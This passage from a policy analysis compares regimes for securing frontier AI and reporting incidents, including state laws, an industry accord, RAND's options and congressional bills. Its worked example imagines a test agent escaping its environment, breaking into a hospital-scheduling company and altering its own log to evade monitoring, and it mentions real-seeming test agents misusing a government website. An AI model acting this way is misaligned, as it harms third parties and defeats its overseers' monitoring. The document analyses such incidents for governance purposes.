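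Suppose a disastrous theft would cost $12 billion in total, as in the earlier example, and a further control would cut its annual probability from 2% to 1% for $200 million a year. The control would reduce expected losses by only $120 million a year, so on those figures alone it isn't worth buying. But a legislature might still require it, because most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk and some of it might be irreversible. Engineers can estimate the probabilities and costs, but they have no special knowledge of how much extra weight such harm should get.

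Setting a security control often means deciding how much risk to accept, so the two are hard to separate in practice. A committee that sets a 180-day requirement has decided that the remaining danger is tolerable, even if its members discussed only network speeds. One that requires "proportionate" protection has left the decision to the developer or its assessor. Committees could state which attackers a control should stop and how much risk they expect to remain. An accountable public body could then accept that risk or ask for a stricter control.

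Setting the secret cyber threshold also requires such a decision. Someone has to judge how capable a model must be before the public should worry about it, and testing expertise settles only part of that. Because the review is voluntary, a badly placed threshold does less harm than a bad licensing rule would. But if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the same threshold, the NSA's director would in effect be setting the country's tolerance for this risk without public debate. Congress could avoid that by defining the general level of concern in the statute and leaving the classified tests to the NSA.

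Even then, Congress would represent only Americans. Someone could use weights stolen in California against a hospital in Nairobi, whose patients have no vote in the United States. Trade law offers one way to deal with differences between countries. As OMB explains, WTO members base their food-safety rules on international standards where these exist, but a country can set a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification or follows WTO rules on assessing risk. Countries could similarly share a method for measuring how well a frontier AI developer protects its weights, and each could decide what result to require before allowing a model to be sold.

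Some countries would have more power than others to use that choice. *Standardisation, Institutions and the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* (2007) describes how developing countries often have to reform their rules to meet an international benchmark before they can reach valuable export markets. With frontier AI, developing countries would mostly be customers, and an AI developer might leave a small market rather than rebuild its data centres. The European Union can credibly demand stronger protection, but Kenya would probably have to do so together with other countries, or persuade the body that writes the common standard to raise the minimum.

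## Ways to coordinate the bodies

None of the candidates has enough knowledge, money, legal power and public standing to secure frontier AI alone, so several will have to share the work. If they divide it badly, two bodies may do the same job, or a job may go undone because each expects the other to do it. Developers may also receive conflicting instructions.

Some duplication already exists. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the security frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published. Together, the companies drew on at least six outside documents, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 42001, RAND's report on model weights and guidance from the NSA. An auditor who had checked one company would have to learn different requirements for the next, and a customer couldn't easily compare the results.

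### One agent incident and four sets of reporting rules

Suppose a large developer in California is testing an unreleased agent on a long programming task. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that over the weekend the agent left its test environment, logged in to the systems of a company that schedules operations for hospitals in Ohio and Germany, and altered its own activity log so that the monitoring software missed all this. The hospitals have lost a day's bookings, but no patient has been harmed. Neither the developer nor an attacker told the agent to do this, so it is an agent incident under the October practices.

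| Rules | Who hears about it | Force | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practices, October 2026 | Affected parties, CAISSI, SISC and, where appropriate, the public | Voluntary | None that binds | None |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory for a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | 16 March |
| California's SB 53, imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | Compulsory if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 2 March, if patients are in danger |
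| New York's RAISE Act | The state's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | Compulsory from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 4 March |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A commitment by signatories | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 6 March, or 3 March for disruption |

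The Code also allows 10 days when someone has died and 15 days for other serious harm. The AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers must also make any reports to CISA or the police that other laws require.

The developer could end up reporting one event to New York on Thursday, to the Commission on Saturday and to California 12 days after New York. The deadlines also run from different moments: California's from discovery, New York's from a determination that an incident occurred, and the Code's from when the developer learns that its model was involved. On the first day, some of the engineers who should be finding out what else the agent touched will be answering lawyers' questions about which deadlines have started.

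Under California's SB 53, developers must report stolen weights or loss of control as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is injured. Even if no one is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The altered log might meet these conditions. If the agent had broken in without hiding anything, the developer might not have had to report the break-in to California.

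The scheduling company could easily be left uninformed about the break-in. The state laws and the Code require reports to public authorities, but none of them sets a deadline for telling the victim. The October practices ask developers to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, but they are voluntary. If the scheduling company counts as critical infrastructure, it may owe CISA its own report within 72 hours once the rules under the 2022 law apply, but it can't send one until somebody tells it about the break-in.

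Conflicting demands are harder to handle. Investigators might want the company to leave the stolen account open for two days to see whether another copy of the agent uses it, while CISA wants it closed immediately. The NSA might consider the agent's method too dangerous to put in an email, while the Commission asks for a description of what happened. None of the rules in the table determines whose request takes priority.

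California's law offers a partial remedy for duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then meets the state requirement. The October practices would be a poor candidate because they are voluntary and have no binding deadline, but a compulsory federal rule could replace at least one of the reports.

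### What RAND's researchers took from other industries

Besides comparing American security regimes, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They count seven regimes, although their list of cases has eight entries:

- nuclear reactors, high-risk chemical plants, the electricity grid and health records, each with its own regime;
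- contractors that hold classified information, contractors that hold other sensitive defence information, and cloud services that federal agencies use;
- the payment card industry's standard for protecting card data, the only case in the list that industry oversees alone.

The electricity regime comes closest to the joint arrangements people now propose for AI. An industry-funded corporation drafts the security standards with the utilities' help. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order the corporation to deal with a new threat, but it doesn't write the text. Approved standards are binding, with fines for breaches, so a utility that receives conflicting advice knows which document it has to obey.

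The chemical regime shows a weakness of relying on a statute. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so the Department of Homeland Security could no longer enforce the standards.

The researchers drew their four elements from these cases: capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. Requirements can prescribe a safeguard, state an outcome, or tie the safeguard to the company's own risks. Verification includes audits, inspections and incident reports, and enforcement ranges from fines to the loss of a benefit, such as permission to sell to the government. A regime that required two people to approve any export of model weights would need someone competent to write the rule, clear wording, an inspector to read the approval records, and a penalty for a developer that let one person export weights alone.

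They add two principles: an open process that involves the affected companies, and requirements proportionate to each company's risk and means.

The cases support this list reasonably well, but they can't show how much each element contributes. Mitch and colleagues picked the regimes for their variety, and a regime with weak inspectors may also have had vague rules. They also warn that some features may result from political bargains, so they don't present any regime as a model to copy.

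### RAND's four options

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer of high-risk models would register each model, assess itself and receive a risk tier. It would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Afterwards it would face audits, quarterly risk reports and break-in tests by government staff. The institute could fine the developer or suspend its operations. Companies would presumably take disputes to the courts, as they do with other regulators.

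Authorisation for federal use would extend the existing approval programme for cloud services. The Office of Management and Budget would set the policy and the General Services Administration would run the programme. Outside assessors would check developers against requirements that are stricter for more sensitive data. A developer that failed would lose its authorisation and its federal business, but could still sell to other customers.

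To certify its members, an industry consortium would have separate committees for standards, compliance and disputes. Outside assessors would audit members, and a public registry would list those that passed. The consortium could suspend or remove a certificate and publish the reason. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the consortium's rules.

The last option, voluntary collaboration, has no common requirements to enforce. Government and developers would work together on standards and share intelligence, and the government would give developers access to official break-in testing and staff vetting. The vetting could help a lot with spies, because a company can't tell from a job applicant's references whether they work for a foreign intelligence service.

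Mitch and colleagues rated the options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they assume that each option works as intended. The "high" for government enforcement assumes that Congress passes the law and funds enough inspectors. The study found that regimes with weak capacity get less compliance, so an institute with CAISSI's present budget might do no better than a well-funded industry programme.

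The scale is also coarse. Certification and voluntary collaboration both score "high" on limiting the burden, though a certified company has to pay for audits and fix the problems they find, while the researchers say voluntary collaboration imposes no burden at all. The options can be combined. A federal buyer could accept an industry certificate for most requirements and send its own testers to check the rest, so a developer wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice.

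Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and how much the market already rewards security, and they don't recommend a single option. Somebody who thinks catastrophe is possible should accept the heavier burden of government enforcement. They finished their interviews well before the agent incidents of 2026, when several developers learned that their test environments didn't contain what they were testing. Those incidents strengthen the case for verification.

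### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 falls between industry certification and voluntary collaboration. It has outside audits but no common certificate and no penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
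2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

In the example, the internal team should notice that the monitoring software missed the agent, the auditor should ask why, and the directors should hear from both. An executive who wanted to keep the incident quiet would have to get past three groups of people, which is better than having none of these layers. But all the reports go to the company's own board, and the four layers include no way to warn the hospitals.

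Under the accord, each company writes its own controls, at least until the signatories' regular meetings produce joint standards. Those meetings add to an already crowded set of industry groups. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the forum but didn't sign. Three of the signatories are also planning the Standards Authority. Any of these groups could write a rule on reporting agent incidents, and a developer in two of them might have to follow two versions.

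President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, objects to companies writing the rules at all. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wants companies to pay for the damage when they design agents recklessly, and wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. Enforcement would then fall to the courts. That might make developers more careful, but a court case comes after the damage and would not establish which agency to contact.

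Auditors also have a difficult job. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If the auditor can't tell why the agent altered its log, the directors won't learn why from the audit.

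### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Crowell & Moring lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them represents NIST or the Commerce Department, although CAISSI receives voluntary incident reports and NIST writes most of the relevant guidance.

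The Force has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. The accord's signatories have promised their minimum internal standards by 31 January. If both meet these deadlines, the companies will publish their standards one day before the government says what it wants from them.

Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). A central priority for the Force is settling how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond, and it is considering making reports compulsory. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems.

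That case was relatively easy to coordinate because the victim was a federal department and other officials could pressure the developer. A scheduling company in Ohio has no such connections. A mandatory rule would help the company more, if the rule required notice to victims as well as to the government.

The Force can recommend a rule but has no evident power to impose one on private companies. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and another president could try something similar. A statute would have a stronger legal basis and be harder for the next administration to revoke. The president can also settle a disagreement between the NSA and CISA, since both answer to him, but he has no such authority over New York or the European Commission.

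Compulsory reporting could discourage voluntary reporting. A developer that must report break-ins might stop mentioning near-misses, especially if the recipient shares them with an agency like Ferguson's, which can take companies to court. Aviation dealt with this by keeping voluntary reports separate from compulsory ones. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential accounts of near-misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to suspend a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, still investigates accidents and violations. CAISSI could collect confidential reports for AI in the same way if agencies that punish companies had no access to its files.

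Some members of Congress have asked for broader coordination. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

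### A self-regulatory body with a government overseer

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to give the six signatories implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows this model from chairing the agency that oversees FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen explains how the new organisation could win trust.

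Nguyen thinks nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He expects them to measure whether a model can develop itself, how good it is at cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and how well they can control it. Security officials may care more about whether it can produce classified insights, and civil society groups may worry more about leaks of personal data. He therefore wants a national laboratory or federally funded research centre to bring the security agencies' priorities to the organisation, and a technology policy group to do the same for the public.

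Government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and hospitals that use frontier models would join in a separate membership category and advise on standards. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer chosen by the Force. Allied countries' institutes, such as Britain's, would also have a forum. The organisation and the Force would agree on notification procedures for major incidents.

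This would expose disagreements with fairly little effort. A hospital group that wanted victims told within 24 hours could at least make the companies explain a refusal. But Nguyen describes the overseer as a source of clarity and transparency, and leaves the Force to assess whether government needs further legal powers over the organisation. Without those powers, the companies could hear the overseer's opinion and still keep their rule. The overseer would also need a permanent office, since the Force's assignment runs for only 120 days.

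### A hazard scale written jointly

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy paper, would put government in charge of the standard. It names no author or congressional office, so its level of support is hard to judge.

NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for putting it into practice. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match the hazard level.

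The paper takes biosafety levels as one of its models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health jointly write the American manual on those levels. The manual is advisory, but other rules and funding conditions require many laboratories to follow it. So agencies can write a scale together and leave enforcement to others.

The agencies would need a rule for disagreements, though. Suppose the scale has five levels and the two-person rule for exporting weights starts at level 3. NIST's tests put a model at level 2, while the NSA's classified tests put it at level 4. If the highest rating counts, the NSA can impose safeguards alone, for reasons it may not be able to explain. If the agencies average their ratings, the model is at level 3 and gets the two-person rule, but not the stronger level 4 safeguards that the NSA thought necessary. If they must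 agree, the model has no level until they do. The paper names no lead agency and doesn't choose between these rules.

The paper also doesn't say which agency would employ the examiners. Examiners could solve part of the reporting problem, because one with access to the network logs might have seen the agent leave on Saturday. The paper spells out consequences mainly for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and significant incidents, and those that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. It is less clear what happens if an examiner finds that a commercial model lacks a safeguard and the developer does nothing.

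Six months is ambitious for agencies with such different methods, especially given the delays to NIST's overlays. A broad scale is easier to write than a catalogue, but the scale has to include the required safeguards, which take the most time.

### Bills that say who decides

Several proposals in Congress are more definite about who makes the final decision. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review each covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the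 government missed its deadline.

That default protects companies from endless reviews, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by being slow. And because the review comes before release, the agent in the example could have broken into the scheduling company before the NSA had seen it.

Cantwell's own framework comes closer to that case. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that, under the framework, NIST would write risk-based standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check the safeguards before release. The standards would cover agents that escape secure testing environments, and developers would have to report any loss of control over an agent.

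Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would place almost all oversight under the Commerce Department. Developers would report major incidents to the department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill would bar other federal agencies from suspending one. It would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which would reduce developers' paperwork.

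This is the clearest answer to conflicting demands, since a single judge would rule on requests from a single department. But the government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The break-in at the scheduling company would fall far below that threshold. Anthropic also has an interest in a high threshold, because its own models were forced off the market in June.

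| Arrangement | Who writes | Who checks | Who enforces | Who settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company; later perhaps the signatories together | Internal team and outside auditor | The company's board | Nobody outside the company |
| Reporting rule under consideration by the Force | The Force recommends; the author of a binding rule is undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The president, for federal agencies only |
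| Nguyen's proposal | Self-regulatory organisation, with outside advice | Undecided; a laboratory or research centre helps choose what to measure | Undecided | A government overseer hears complaints |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, laboratories and agencies jointly | Federal examiners inside companies | Liability and penalties for defence AI; unclear for other models | Nobody named |
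| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, with the Defense Department and NSA | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, unless government misses the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets duties; developers write safety plans | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce Department, through a court | A federal judge |

Congress has its own coordination problem. The American AI Security Act has gone to both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, which oversee different agencies. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants a select committee to bring work on AI together when his party takes the majority in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, thinks taking AI away from the existing committees makes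 no sense, and that the incoming Democratic chairs have not endorsed the idea. Cruz does hope the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. But any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry.
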